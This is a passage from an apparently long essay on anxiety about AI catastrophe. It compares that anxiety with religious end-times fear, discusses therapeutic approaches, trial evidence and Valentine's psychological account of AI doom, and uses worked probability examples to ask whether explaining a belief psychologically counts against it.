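| Trusted authorities | Parents and pastors, who usually agree with one another | Researchers and company insiders, who openly disagree |
| Dates | Scripture discourages them, but some preachers set them | Mostly probabilities over a period, with some near-certain short forecasts |
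| Moral demand | Avoid sin and convert others | Help prevent the catastrophe, or at least don't contribute to it |
| Reward for believers | Believers go to heaven | None, since extinction would kill everyone |
| Openness to evidence | A date can fail, but "at any moment" can't | Experiments and new systems can change estimates, though critics say that some versions of the theory explain away every result |
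| Causal mechanism | An act of God | A series of technical and political steps that people can examine |
| Whether unbelievers share the fear | Rarely, except for former believers | People of any religion or none can share it |

The two kinds of distress are most alike in the moral duty people feel, which has no natural limit in either case. Nabb felt she had to save her teacher's baby, and the person agonising over cocoa feels responsible for everybody.

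Religious end-times fear feels different from fear of AI because believers can expect a reward. Under Ajoy's doctrine, the state of her conscience would decide where she went, so she had a reason to search it. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had worried about it, so Daniel has much less to gain from examining himself. Roko's basilisk is an unusual case where someone added a personal punishment to the AI story.

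Early exposure may affect how long the fear lasts. Pledger learned his fear before he could question it, whereas most adults now afraid of AI had years of ordinary life first. Their fear may therefore be easier to treat, but nobody has compared the two groups. Parents also have reason to be careful about what young children hear. A father who sees a one in ten chance of catastrophe can hold that estimate and still keep his seven-year-old from hearing that she may never grow up.

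Dates need more care, because a forecast can count for something when it fails without being refuted. Suppose you have equal confidence in two forecasters. One gives a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe within three years, and the other gives 5 per cent. The first therefore gives a 30 per cent chance of three safe years and the second gives 95 per cent. If three years pass safely, your confidence in the first should fall from 50 per cent to

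0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95) = 0.24

or 24 per cent. If he had said 10 per cent instead of 70, it would fall only to about 49 per cent. Mhlakela left no room for a safe 25 September, so his prediction simply failed.

Religious end-times fear and fear of AI catastrophe are both common, so popularity does little to distinguish them. Religion News Service reports that 39 per cent of American adults believe humanity is living in the end times, while 53 per cent told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. If popularity were good evidence, it would support both beliefs. The more important difference is that the rapture makes sense only to someone who accepts a particular reading of scripture, whereas a Catholic and an atheist can examine the same experiment on an AI model and argue about what it means.

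### Why failed prophecies can't settle the question about AI

The long record of failed predictions that the world would end is weaker evidence against AI catastrophe than it seems. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it, so anyone who checks will find only failures. The predictions also came from very different sources. Mhlakela's came from a dream, which has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligent system, so his mistake isn't evidence that predictions about AI are wrong.

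The record shows that sincerity is poor evidence that a belief is true. Laughead lost his job for promoting Martin's prediction of a flood, and the members of the Dami Mission apparently believed what they preached. Jacob Coxon's willingness to leave Anthropic before his equity vested is good evidence that he means what he says about extinction, but judging whether he is right requires looking at his reasons.

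The harm also doesn't depend on whether the feared event is really coming. Frazier's childhood grief would have been just as painful if the rapture had been due when she was forty, and the hours Naomi spends repeating her prayers would be no better spent. Such cases can help a therapist get Hana to stop checking the news, but they don't show whether the news is wrong.

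## How therapists treat a fear that rests on a disputed belief

Naomi's therapist can help her pray once and go to bed without deciding whether the rapture is coming. When a patient fears AI catastrophe, therapists may find it harder to avoid judging the belief. Evidence does bear on how dangerous AI is, and in the most widely studied talk therapy for anxiety, patients weigh the evidence for what they fear. But the therapist may know less about AI than the patient, and the experts disagree.

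### What clinicians have said

Most clinicians who have spoken publicly about anxiety over AI call it understandable, but few of them are talking about extinction. Candice Thompson, the Silicon Valley therapist who has "never seen an existential threat like this", also said that it affects "even my clients who are not working in tech", Coleman reports. Natalie Buchwald, a counsellor in Manhattan, tells technology workers that their nervous system "isn't overreacting" to an open-ended threat to their jobs and professional identity.

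In *I think I have AI anxiety*, Blashki (2026), who teaches at the University of Melbourne, describes a patient who told him, half-smiling, about being anxious over AI. He didn't think the patient had clinical anxiety. He calls such worry "not irrational" and finds that it usually eases once it becomes specific and actionable. This is plausible for a worry about privacy, but Daniel's fear is already specific, and describing it more precisely wouldn't give him anything to do about it.

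In *AI and Existential Dread*, Edgington and Nelson (2026) write about adolescents who feel replaceable after seeing AI outdo them. Their three-page commentary from the University of Toledo contains no patient data. They suggest that clinicians ask open questions about AI, because standard intake forms may miss a sense of futility. Such questions would probably also reveal fears of extinction, which they don't discuss.

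### Concern and anxiety in rational emotive behaviour therapy

The psychologist Albert Ellis, who developed rational emotive behaviour therapy (REBT) in the 1950s, thought that people's rigid demands about events disturb them more than the events themselves do. Walter Matweychuk, who trained under Ellis, applies this idea to anxiety about AI in GoodTherapy's *AI Anxiety*. He distinguishes healthy concern, which leads people to prepare, from unhealthy anxiety, which leads them to avoid the subject.

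In rational emotive behavior therapy (REBT), a concerned person and an anxious one may agree about how likely a bad outcome is. The anxious person thinks it must not happen, would be awful and would be unbearable, whereas the concerned person badly wants it not to happen but thinks she could bear it. Albert Ellis, who developed REBT, preferred to let patients assume the worst was true and then work on their attitude to it, so a therapist who does this doesn't need an opinion on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

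Matweychuk's examples are mostly about work, and some of them don't carry over to extinction. He suggests that someone who dreads becoming obsolete tell herself that it would be quite bad, but that layoffs have happened before and she can adapt. Nobody can adapt to extinction, and a patient could fairly reply that the death of everyone deserves the word "awful". The demand for a guarantee is easier to work on. Daniel can want desperately for his daughter to grow up without thinking he is entitled to a guarantee that she will. Tonight he has to bear only the uncertainty, as he has for years.

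Matweychuk also tells readers to ask whether a frightening thought is realistic, and adds that most catastrophic fears about AI are "exaggerated and unprovable". But if nobody can prove anything about the danger, a therapist has no firm estimate to show that the fear is exaggerated.

### Testing the belief

Cognitive therapy, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, treats a frightening thought as a hypothesis. The patient writes the thought down, rates how strongly she believes it, lists the evidence for and against it, and works out a more balanced version. Therapists call this cognitive restructuring, and they often add an experiment. For example, a man who is sure he will faint in a supermarket goes to one to see whether he does. The method suits him because his therapist knows that panic rarely makes people faint, and because he can test his fear the same day.

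Suppose Ines, the librarian who sees a 20 per cent chance of AI catastrophe this century, goes to a therapist called Martin. He asks for her most frightening thought, and she writes, "There's a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone I love." As evidence, she cites the 2023 survey of researchers and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Martin then asks for evidence against it. When she hesitates, he reminds her that people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, and very little happened. Ines replies that very little happened because programmers had spent years fixing the computers.

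Martin then picks one scenario, in which an AI designs a virus, and points out how much would have to go wrong. Ines agrees, but says a catastrophe could happen in other ways. She asks whether he has read the critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He hasn't, so she spends twenty minutes explaining their arguments, and makes a better case against her fear than he did. At the end he asks her to rate the chance again, and she says twenty, maybe twenty-two.

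Martin has followed the method correctly. It fails partly because he doesn't know enough, but his attack on one scenario wouldn't have achieved much even if he had won. Suppose there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent chance. The chance of at least one happening would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If Martin convinced her that one route was impossible, the total would fall only to about 8.6 per cent.

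A therapist who knows more about AI could also help clients question the scenarios they fear. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for support that helps people "anti-catastrophise", since several of the scenarios they fear require many things to go wrong. This is reasonable for those scenarios, but researchers disagree about whether catastrophe would take a long chain of failures or could come about in many ways, so a therapist who pressed the point would be taking a side in the argument about AI.

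Therapists can use some cognitive techniques without knowing about AI. Jami Dumler, a clinical social worker at Thriveworks, tells people to watch for words like "always" and "never", for predictions stated as facts, and for the assumption that only one outcome is possible. Her example is someone who thinks "I'll never find a job again." The same check would help with a man who says AI will certainly kill everybody by 2030. A therapist using it would find nothing wrong with what Ines wrote, because she stated a probability.

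A therapist can also test what a patient believes about herself. The psychologist Elaine Ryan says in Futurism's *AI Anxiety* that AI stirs up "core beliefs" such as "I'm not good enough" in people who feel outdone by machines. A woman frightened of extinction might instead believe that a good aunt would think about it all day, and Martin could examine that belief without having read anything about AI.

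### Leaving the belief alone

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which Steven Hayes and other psychologists began developing in the 1980s, doesn't require a therapist to judge whether a frightening thought is true. The patient practises noticing the thought as a thought, which ACT therapists call defusion. She accepts the feeling that comes with it instead of fighting it, and then does something she cares about. The therapist asks whether living by the thought works for her.

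The therapist Hannah Boettcher gives an example from her own life in 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*. When she looks at her calendar, part of her thinks she could be doing more good. She finds the argument compelling, and she tries to "unhook" from it rather than refute it. She acknowledges that it points to something important while remembering what happens to her when she acts on it.

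If Martin had used ACT, Ines might have begun with the same sentence about one chance in five. This time he asks what she did the last time the thought came. She says she stopped running the library's Saturday story hour in October. She would look at the toddlers, work out how old they would be in 2040, and lose her place in the book. Martin asks whether she misses it. She does, more than she expected. He suggests that the next time the thought comes, she silently rephrase it as "I'm having the thought that these children won't grow up."

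"That's a trick," Ines says. "The thought is also a forecast." Martin says that it may be a good forecast, but she will still have to decide what to do on Saturday. She goes back to the story hour, feels dreadful halfway through a story, and finishes it. Her estimate is still 20 per cent. In the first version of the session, Martin never found out about the story hour because they spent the time on the evidence.

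The exchange is invented, so it can illustrate how the methods differ but can't prove that ACT works better. ACT also has a disadvantage here because it leaves beliefs alone even when they are badly founded. If Ines had reached 20 per cent by watching a fortnight of videos about one resignation, learning that informed people disagree might make her feel better. Helping her live with the forecast would leave her with a fear she might not need. This matters more if she is about to do something irreversible because of that fear.

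A patient may also feel that asking whether a thought is workable avoids the question of whether it is true. These are separate questions, and Martin can tell her so and explain that he is helping with only one. ACT needn't make her passive either. If she cares about those toddlers' future, acting on her values might include writing to her representative about AI.

Edgington and Nelson recommend acceptance and commitment therapy for adolescents, citing a Cleveland Clinic web page. They also recommend teaching adolescents about AI's limitations and its lack of consciousness, which means correcting their beliefs. Such lessons go out of date quickly. A clinician who told a teenager in 2025 that AI couldn't do original mathematics would have to take it back now. A teenager who fears that AI will kill people also gains little from hearing that it isn't conscious, since a system could be dangerous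 without being conscious.

### Dismissing the belief and endorsing it

A therapist can do harm by dismissing a reasonable belief. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, who treats people working on AI safety, gives an example in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023). A woman he calls Bella is anxious by temperament and becomes afraid of AI. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational. She grows more anxious, and feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her.

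One reader of Ivanov's post asked how to find a therapist who wouldn't mistake talk of human extinction for paranoia or schizophrenia. Another replied that the public statements and polls of 2023 had made the worry so familiar that anyone who suspected psychosis mainly because of it was "just a very bad professional". Half of Americans now tell pollsters that AI could well destroy humanity, which makes that point even harder to deny. But a therapist who doesn't suspect psychosis may still seem dismissive, for example by smiling at the wrong moment.

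According to Boettcher's account of the research, the type of therapy only weakly predicts how well patients do. Better predictors include whether patients feel that they and the therapist are on the same side, whether they find the therapist empathetic and trustworthy, and whether they expect therapy to help. A therapist who dismisses Ines's belief puts all of these at risk. Some of the evidence is correlational, and patients may like their therapists more because they are already improving. But patients who leave early because they feel dismissed would still miss any benefit from later sessions.

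Endorsing a doubtful belief is the opposite mistake. Suppose Marta's therapist has been reading the same headlines and tells her that she is probably right and there isn't much time left. Marta may give this extra weight because her therapist has a doctorate, though it adds no evidence about AI. She is also depressed, so she will easily hear it as confirmation that nothing is worth doing. If she has been thinking about suicide, that could be dangerous.

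Whether a therapist does more harm by dismissing a patient's fear or by sharing their hopelessness depends on the patient. Daniel sleeps badly but functions, and might stop going to a therapist who patronised him. Marta needs treatment so much that a therapist who shares her hopelessness could be worse for her than one who is a little dismissive.

Therapists can avoid both mistakes by separating the belief from the feeling. By saying "If I thought there was a one in five chance of that, I'd be frightened too," a therapist can acknowledge that Ines's fear makes sense given what she believes, without agreeing that she is right about AI or that being frightened every day is good for her. But the therapist has to mean it, and one who privately finds the forecast absurd may not sound convincing.

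### How much a therapist needs to know

A LessWrong user called Whestler saw a therapist for two sessions about AI doom, met "blank looks", and then asked the forum whether anyone had found therapy that worked. The therapist had been so unresponsive that the conversation was harder than talking to a stranger at a party. Whestler had chosen this therapist partly because the preferred ones had no openings, so the problem may have been a bad match more than the subject of AI.

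The replies disagreed about what would help. One person pointed out that some people with a high p(doom) have no anxiety or depression. This person thought a therapist might teach better habits of thought but was unlikely to be competent on AI, and recommended asking for SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. Another thought SSRIs were premature because Whestler hadn't yet said how bad things were. Whestler then said they were particularly bad. A third suggested a therapist or coach from the community, such as Kaj Sotala, so that Whestler wouldn't have to "doompill" the person offering support.

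Whestler also reported feeling better during periods of deliberately not thinking about AI risk, although the belief hadn't changed. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the forecast alone wasn't causing the distress, which supports treating the distress without challenging the belief.

*Knowing too much alone* (2026), by a coach who works with people in AI safety, attributes the difficulty to therapists' lack of background in AI. The coach writes that a client may spend most of a session explaining computing power and AI agents before getting to the anxiety, or that the therapist may quickly reassure them that somebody must have the problem under control. The coach admits having a professional interest and reasoning mostly by analogy with climate anxiety.

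Some of that explaining is probably unnecessary. Martin didn't need to understand computing power to ask about the story hour. A patient may prefer explaining AI to admitting that she is lonely, and a therapist who shares her interest could spend the session discussing it with her. But if feeling understood matters as much as Boettcher says, a therapist who knows what alignment means has an advantage even if he never mentions it.

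A post on the same forum, *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026), calls for a vetted network of therapists who "get it". A coach replied that there was already plenty of capacity. One directory listed 80 providers, yet the coach had received only about a dozen inquiries outside conferences in nearly five years. Specialists also bring risks, because they are more likely to share the patient's fears and will rarely tell her that informed people think the danger is small.

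### What neutrality requires

A therapist will almost certainly have an opinion about whether AI is going to kill everyone. Debates about religion in therapy have raised the same problem. Hess and Reber (2026), in *7 signs your counselor may be undermining your faith*, say that even the best mental health professional "is not neutral" toward religion. DuHadway (2026), in *Good therapy does not undermine faith*, writes from a therapist's perspective that treating "every hard question as a threat" underestimates a religion. By the same reasoning, a therapist who never allows discussion of Ines's belief shows it little respect.

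So neutrality has to depend on how the therapist uses his opinion. If Ines asks Martin whether he thinks she is wrong, she will take silence as a yes. He could answer that he would guess lower than 20 per cent, that he hasn't studied the subject, and that he can help her whichever of their estimates is closer. This is honest and gives his guess no more weight than it deserves. It would be worse to keep quiet and then steer her towards his own estimate by asking only for evidence against hers.

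The opinion can also slip into ordinary advice. Blashki writes that stories of AI agents "taking over" attract dystopian interpretations, while the more immediate risks tend to be practical, such as poor security. He may be right about which risks are more immediate, but a patient who fears extinction could reasonably take this as a judgment on her prediction.

Some therapists are frightened of AI themselves. *Will Computers Replace Psychotherapists?*, an essay on a website for therapists, predicts that computers will quickly displace human therapists and suggests that humanity might not survive. A frightened therapist can still treat this fear, just as a doctor who has had cancer can treat cancer patients. His own fear becomes a problem when he asks a client about the latest model because he wants to know for himself, or avoids her worst fear because he can't bear to hear it. He should then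 get help from a colleague or refer her to someone else.

Professional codes support this in general terms. The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from taking on work if they know, or should know, that personal problems will probably keep them from doing it competently. The American Counseling Association tells counsellors to avoid imposing their own values and beliefs on clients. Neither rule mentions AI. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* does, but only to advise clinicians about patients who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

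The association has been more specific about climate change. A 2017 report it produced with the environmental group ecoAmerica described eco-anxiety as "a chronic fear of environmental doom". The association could rely on a scientific consensus that the climate is warming dangerously. A professional body that called fear of AI realistic or exaggerated would have no such consensus to rely on, and expertise in psychology wouldn't make up for that. It could still tell therapists that believing AI is dangerous isn't by itself a symptom.

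### Evidence from trials

None of these clinicians cites a trial of any treatment for AI doom distress, and there may be none, because the subject is so new. The closest evidence is from Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In a comment on the forum post about AI safety workers, its operations lead wrote that participants in earlier groups seemed to gain four to eight productive hours a week. This is the organisation's own estimate for people in effective altruism generally, and productive hours can increase without any reduction in fear.

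The case for treatment therefore rests on studies of other problems. Boettcher puts the average effect of psychotherapy, compared with no treatment, at about 0.8 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated patient would do better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 71 per cent of the time. If therapy had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. But this average covers many conditions, and for most of them nobody disputes the facts behind the fear.

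Fear that cancer will return is a closer match, because the danger is real and no therapist can honestly promise that it won't happen. In 2017 Butow and colleagues reported a trial of a programme called ConquerFear with 222 survivors of breast cancer, bowel cancer or melanoma. The programme taught people to redirect their attention, respond differently to worrying thoughts, check for symptoms sensibly but not constantly, and plan around what they valued. Their fear fell more than that of survivors who learned relaxation instead, and the difference remained six months later.

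A meta-analysis by Tauber and colleagues (2019) combined 23 controlled trials of psychological treatment for fear of cancer recurrence. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, which means a treated patient would do better than a comparison patient about 59 per cent of the time. The benefit is modest, though some comparison patients also received help. Newer therapies, which deal mainly with how people respond to their thoughts, had an average effect of 0.42, compared with 0.24 for traditional cognitive behavioural therapy, which deals more with the content of those thoughts. This is only weak evidence for leaving the belief alone, because the two kinds of therapy were mostly tested in different trials with different patients.

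These studies show that people can become less afraid of a real danger without proof that they are safe. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an oncologist can often give a patient a recurrence rate based on thousands of similar cases, and a clear scan is reassuring in a way that an uneventful month in AI isn't. Daniel is also afraid for everyone, whereas cancer patients are afraid for themselves and perhaps their families.

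Climate distress shares more of these features. In 2023 Lindhe and colleagues published a small randomised trial of online cognitive behavioural therapy with 60 people distressed about climate change. Those who received the therapy had fewer symptoms of depression and less stress afterwards than those on a waiting list. Because the comparison group was only waiting, some of the benefit may have come from attention and the expectation of getting better.

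Results from patients may also not apply to people who aren't ill. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* describes a survey of AI safety workers in which 54 per cent reported anxiety or worry, but few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Treatment might help people without a disorder less because they have less distress to begin with.

A trial for AI doom distress would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign frightened people to cognitive restructuring, ACT or a waiting list, and record their p(doom), distress and daily functioning before and after. If the ACT group slept better and went back to work while their p(doom) stayed the same, that would be good evidence that therapists can treat the fear without settling whether the forecast is right. If people improved only when their estimates fell, therapists would have a much harder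 problem, because they would need to know whether the lower estimates were correct.

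## When explaining a belief by psychology counts against it

A therapist can treat Ines without deciding whether her forecast is right. Critics sometimes try to settle whether it is right by explaining why she believes it, perhaps because she is anxious, had an unhappy childhood, or joined a group of frightened people. Any of these explanations may be true, but it's much less clear that they give anyone a reason to think AI is safe.

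### Valentine's account of AI terror

The most detailed psychological explanation comes from Michael Smith, who felt the terror himself. Smith, who writes on LessWrong as Valentine, helped found the Center for Applied Rationality. He remembers 2015 and 2016 as his worst years among people worried about AI. Even deciding what to do with the rubbish at a workshop seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive. At other times he despaired, and he had what he calls "a brush with severe depression and suicide".

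In *Here's the exit*, which he posted in November 2022, Valentine compares this terror to an addiction. It works roughly like this:

1. A person carries an old emotional pain that feels unbearable.
2. Thinking hard about something else dulls it.
3. The mind blames the pain on an outside threat, and AI seems terrible enough to account for it.
4. Reading and strategizing about AI distract the person but leave the pain as it was, so the need to do more of it returns.

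Valentine's main evidence is how the body reacts. He argues that if your heart is racing over a danger that nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect, you aren't perceiving your situation accurately, which he calls hallucinating. He also points out that the same news of a mass shooting saddens some people and shatters others, so the difference must lie mostly in the listeners. His remedy is to pause when thoughts of AI come up, notice your feet and breathing for a few seconds, and gradually learn to bear the feeling underneath. He thinks people who haven't done this are more likely to make the AI problem worse than to help.

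His second post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, from 2025, is more tentative and traces the cause further back, to infancy. He supposes that many very clever people suffered before they had any idea of a mother or of time, perhaps because nobody held them, and that the pain became part of how they see the whole world. An infant can only cry, and the adult equivalent is to describe the world as horrifying. When other people agree, this feels like being heard, but it doesn't comfort them as being picked up would comfort an infant, so they describe the world in still worse terms. A community of such people would keep agreeing that things were getting worse, whatever was happening. Valentine borrows a friend's comparison to a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a sound seems to rise in pitch for ever.

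He says he isn't sure that any of this is happening, and he doesn't use it to argue that AI is safe. He thinks there is "a real concern", and in the discussion below the post he put the chance that the risk is entirely psychological projection at "nonzero, but close to zero". He claims that fear may lead people to exaggerate a real danger and make them worse at dealing with it. Someone trapped in a burning building can have a panic attack, and proving that the building is on fire doesn't show that they aren't panicking.

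### Replies to Valentine

Some readers didn't recognise themselves in the description. One replied to the first post that they had experienced nothing like it but still thought AI likely to wipe out humanity. Others were in pain but didn't share the belief. A commenter on the second post had lived with an anxiety disorder all their life and wasn't very worried about AI. Another, who claimed to be more traumatised than most people on the forum, expected advanced AI to arrive much later than most members did.

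Valentine answered that most kinds of trauma don't turn people into alcoholics either. That is fair, since a cause needn't produce its effect every time. But if many people believe in the danger without terror, terror can't be the general explanation of the belief. Still, all these reports are self-reports, and on Valentine's account people in this state can't recognize it in themselves, so a reader can't refute him by denying a hidden pain. He accepts that this makes the idea hard to test, and says that someone who is quite sure of their view of AI could sensibly ignore it.

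A second complaint was that the argument would fit any cause. One reader pointed out that a Red Sox fan also suffers over something outside himself, so by that argument he too is addicted and needs to sober up. If the same diagnosis applies to baseball, climate change and AI, we can't use it to decide which of them is worth worrying about.

Another reader objected to the rule about minutes with an example. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second would take nearly 28 hours. Your life is in danger, though no particular minute matters. Someone replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help, and that you would do better to work through the combinations calmly. Both seem right. The panic is imprudent because it makes escape less likely, but the danger is real.

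Valentine has probably described some people well. One reader who still thought AI might kill everyone said the advice in the first post would once have been tremendously good for them. Another had two friends who spiralled in the same way about the environment. This reader thought the friends' anxiety had ordinary medical causes, and that blaming it on the fate of the planet made them feel caring and kept them from seeing a doctor. Owen, whose panic moved from nuclear war to AI, may be a similar case.

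A commenter on the second post suggested telling the two kinds of people apart by what they read. Predictions of the year in which AI will surpass humans are gripping, but they get more attention than their importance for strategy warrants. Research on what goes on inside an AI system is useful but stirs few emotions. Someone who follows every new prediction and has no interest in the research is probably choosing what to read based on emotion. The commenter guessed that this describes most people involved in AI safety, but hadn't counted.

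Other readers offered different explanations. Nate Showell thought doom appeals to people because it excuses them from small, unpleasant tasks like washing the dishes, which hardly matter if the world is ending. Someone else thought that people who feel alone with unusual ideas find company in a shared worry. Each explanation probably fits some people, but nobody has tested any of them, and similar ones are a little too easy to invent.

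### The check in 2028

To test his view, Valentine proposed that if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it had in 2025, people should consider whether emotion was producing the predictions. He chose the date because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development goes disastrously wrong within a few years.

Commenters quickly found problems with the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they expected to be alive and well in 2028. Another pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but very weak evidence about how dangerous it will be. Waiting to see whether anyone dies when it arrives would settle the matter, but only by risking those deaths. Valentine conceded that he had misunderstood the forecasts and that a fair date was much harder to set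 than he had thought.

The condition may not be met anyway. One commenter said that if AI hadn't produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, they would become somewhat less confident that current methods lead to superintelligence. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so the end of 2026 already feels quite different from the middle of 2025. Valentine could still be right, because people's terror of AI could have another source even if AI is advancing quickly.

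### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to accept a chemical structure, but nobody rejects this one because of the dream, since chemists have had many chances to test it.

One reader accused Valentine of a version of this fallacy that C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, in which you assume that your opponent is wrong and then explain how he came to be so silly. A second reader gave an example in which one person argues that AI could take over by 2030, and another replies that the first is traumatised and concludes that the argument fails. The reply doesn't identify any flaw in the argument. Another commenter pointed out that whether it is dangerous to build a superintelligence that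 nobody can control doesn't depend on whether Geoffrey Hinton was held as a baby. Valentine denied that he was arguing this way, and since he grants that the danger is real, he is mostly innocent of the fallacy. People who repeat his theory may be less careful.

### When the origin of a belief does matter

But learning where a belief came from should sometimes make you doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Suppose you learn that somebody once slipped you this pill, and you have no other reason for your belief. You should no longer be sure that Napoleon lost, even though he did, but you shouldn't conclude that he won either. If you then read in a history book that he lost, the pill is no longer a reason for doubt.

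The story of the pill is a debunking explanation, meaning it accounts for why someone holds a belief and would do so equally well if the belief were false. It removes whatever support the belief seemed to get from your holding it, but doesn't affect other evidence.

Most psychological explanations of alarm about AI debunk it only partly, and a little arithmetic shows what that leaves. Call the risk high if the chance of catastrophe is at least one in ten, and low otherwise. Suppose Owen would be alarmed with probability 0.8 if the risk were high, because there would be more bad news to set him off, and with probability 0.6 if it were low. Learning that he is alarmed should then multiply the odds that the risk is high by

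0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33

A friend who had put the chance that the risk was high at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3) should raise it slightly, to about 31 per cent (odds of 1.33 to 3). If Owen were equally likely to be alarmed whether the risk was high or low, the multiplier would be 1 and the friend should stay at 25 per cent. Owen's alarm would be evidence of safety only if he were more likely to be alarmed when the risk was low.

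A steadier person might be alarmed with probability 0.4 if the risk were high and 0.05 if it were low. Her alarm would multiply the odds that the risk is high by 8, raising the friend's probability from 25 per cent to about 73 per cent. So there is good reason to consider who is alarmed. Owen's calm would also be more informative than his alarm. He would stay calm with probability 0.2 if the risk were high and 0.4 if it were low, so his calm would halve the odds.

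Whether people became alarmed independently also matters. If ten people like Owen each did, their alarm would together multiply the odds by 1.33 ten times, or by nearly 18 in total. But if nine of them were frightened only because the first one was, the alarm of all ten is hardly stronger evidence than his alone. Valentine's picture of people echoing one another's horror has most force here. If it is accurate, agreement within such a group is much weaker evidence than it looks.

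So far the evidence has been Owen's alarm. If he also gives his friend an argument, for example that companies are building systems they don't know how to control, the friend can examine it, and Owen's panic doesn't affect whether it is sound. Valentine would answer that fear affects which arguments people notice, so a frightened group could collect many good arguments for doom and never look for the ones against it. That can happen, but the way to correct it is to find the missing arguments, such as those Barnett and colleagues made against Yudkowsky and Soares, rather than dismiss the existing ones, which still need an answer.

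Ines is in a harder position, since she can't judge the technical arguments and has to rely on researchers. Evidence that trauma had distorted their judgment would matter to her, but it would have to be about those researchers in particular. A commenter on Valentine's second post found it implausible that childhood trauma had warped so many accomplished scientists' views about AI but not their judgment in areas where others could check the results.

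### Whether anxious people are likelier to believe in the danger

If belief in AI catastrophe came mainly from a troubled mind, believers should score higher than other people on neuroticism, the personality trait of being easily upset and prone to anxiety. Some evidence links neuroticism to disliking AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which people who were less neurotic, less lonely, more agreeable or more familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale effects more favourably. *Attitudes towards AI* cites earlier findings that neurotic people felt more eeriness after meeting a lifelike android, and similar results for self-driving cars.

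Neuroticism appears to be only weakly linked to negative attitudes to generative AI. *GAAIS-J*, which tests a Japanese questionnaire on these attitudes, reports a correlation of 0.14, meaning that differences in neuroticism go with only about 2 per cent of the variation in how people rank on negative attitudes. Low agreeableness and low conscientiousness were better predictors. Disliking current generative AI is also very different from believing that its successors will kill everyone.

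The people who take extinction most seriously may not be especially neurotic. In a 2018 survey of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, about 1,500 people answered questions on neuroticism. The men scored lower than men in general. Neuroticism also didn't predict whether respondents prioritized long-term risks, including AI, over causes such as global poverty, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. People can prioritize a risk without being frightened of it, and those who are badly distressed may have left the movement or skipped the survey. Still, the result counts against the view that anxiety is this community's main motive.

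Suppose a better study did find a strong correlation between neuroticism and p(doom). The correlation alone wouldn't show whether anxious people exaggerate the danger, calm people underestimate it, or believing in the danger makes people score as more anxious.

COVID-19 is a useful comparison because the danger was real. *How personality traits shape susceptibility to mental distress in times of crisis* reports that more neurotic people thought they had a higher chance of dying from the disease, and that the gap was widest when infections were high. This doesn't suggest that COVID-19 was harmless. Personality and information can also both contribute to the same fear. In *Determinants of climate anxiety and willingness for climate-friendly behavioral change*, a study of German students, climate anxiety was associated with both neuroticism and greater knowledge of the consequences of climate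 change.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, treats fear of AI catastrophe in a similar way. It suggests that negative biases, a low tolerance of uncertainty, imagined scenarios, media stories and warnings from prominent experts may all reinforce the fear. But not all of these are biases, since an expert's warning can be a good reason to worry.

One of Valentine's commenters proposed a more revealing study. Researchers could measure people's mood with a standard questionnaire, or their heart rate with a smartwatch, and then have them take up something calming, such as exercise or meditation. If people felt better but still believed in the danger, their distress probably wasn't sustaining the belief. If they stopped believing, distress might have been sustaining it, or they might just have had less time to read about AI. Valentine liked the idea but said he was poorly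 suited to run the study.

### "Doomer", "cult" and "mental illness"

Most people who explain away a belief use a label rather than a theory as careful as Valentine's. "Doomer" covers both someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and thinks that high enough to be worth preventing, and someone who puts it at 95 per cent, though the first is closer to many sceptics than to the second. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a forum post, also objects that the word turns a belief based on the evidence so far into part of a person's identity, which makes it harder to think about clearly. A doomer who lowers her estimate has to stop being a doomer, whereas Ines would only have to change a number. Some people who dislike the word still use it because they know of no other that is as widely understood.

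Calling a group a cult is at least a claim that someone could check, by finding out whether the group has a leader whom nobody may contradict, cuts members off from their families, or punishes those who leave. If so, agreement within the group is weak evidence, just as nine people frightened by a tenth add little to his alarm. Some readers of Valentine's first post saw a resemblance. One described friends who tried to outdo one another in proclaiming the end of the world each time a new model came out. But many people who worry about AI have never met a member of that circle, and a group with cultish habits could still be right about a technical question.

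A claim of mental illness sounds more scientific, but it is often just as loose. The title of the post *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* makes fear of AI sound clinical. But the post also argues that nuclear war was a distinct possibility during the Cold War, whereas an AI that turns against humanity is still hypothetical. Someone who believes in the danger can answer that argument, perhaps by pointing out that nuclear weapons were also hypothetical in 1939. They can't answer a charge of paranoia in the same way, because a paranoid person would also deny being paranoid.

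### Testimonial injustice and Chernobyl

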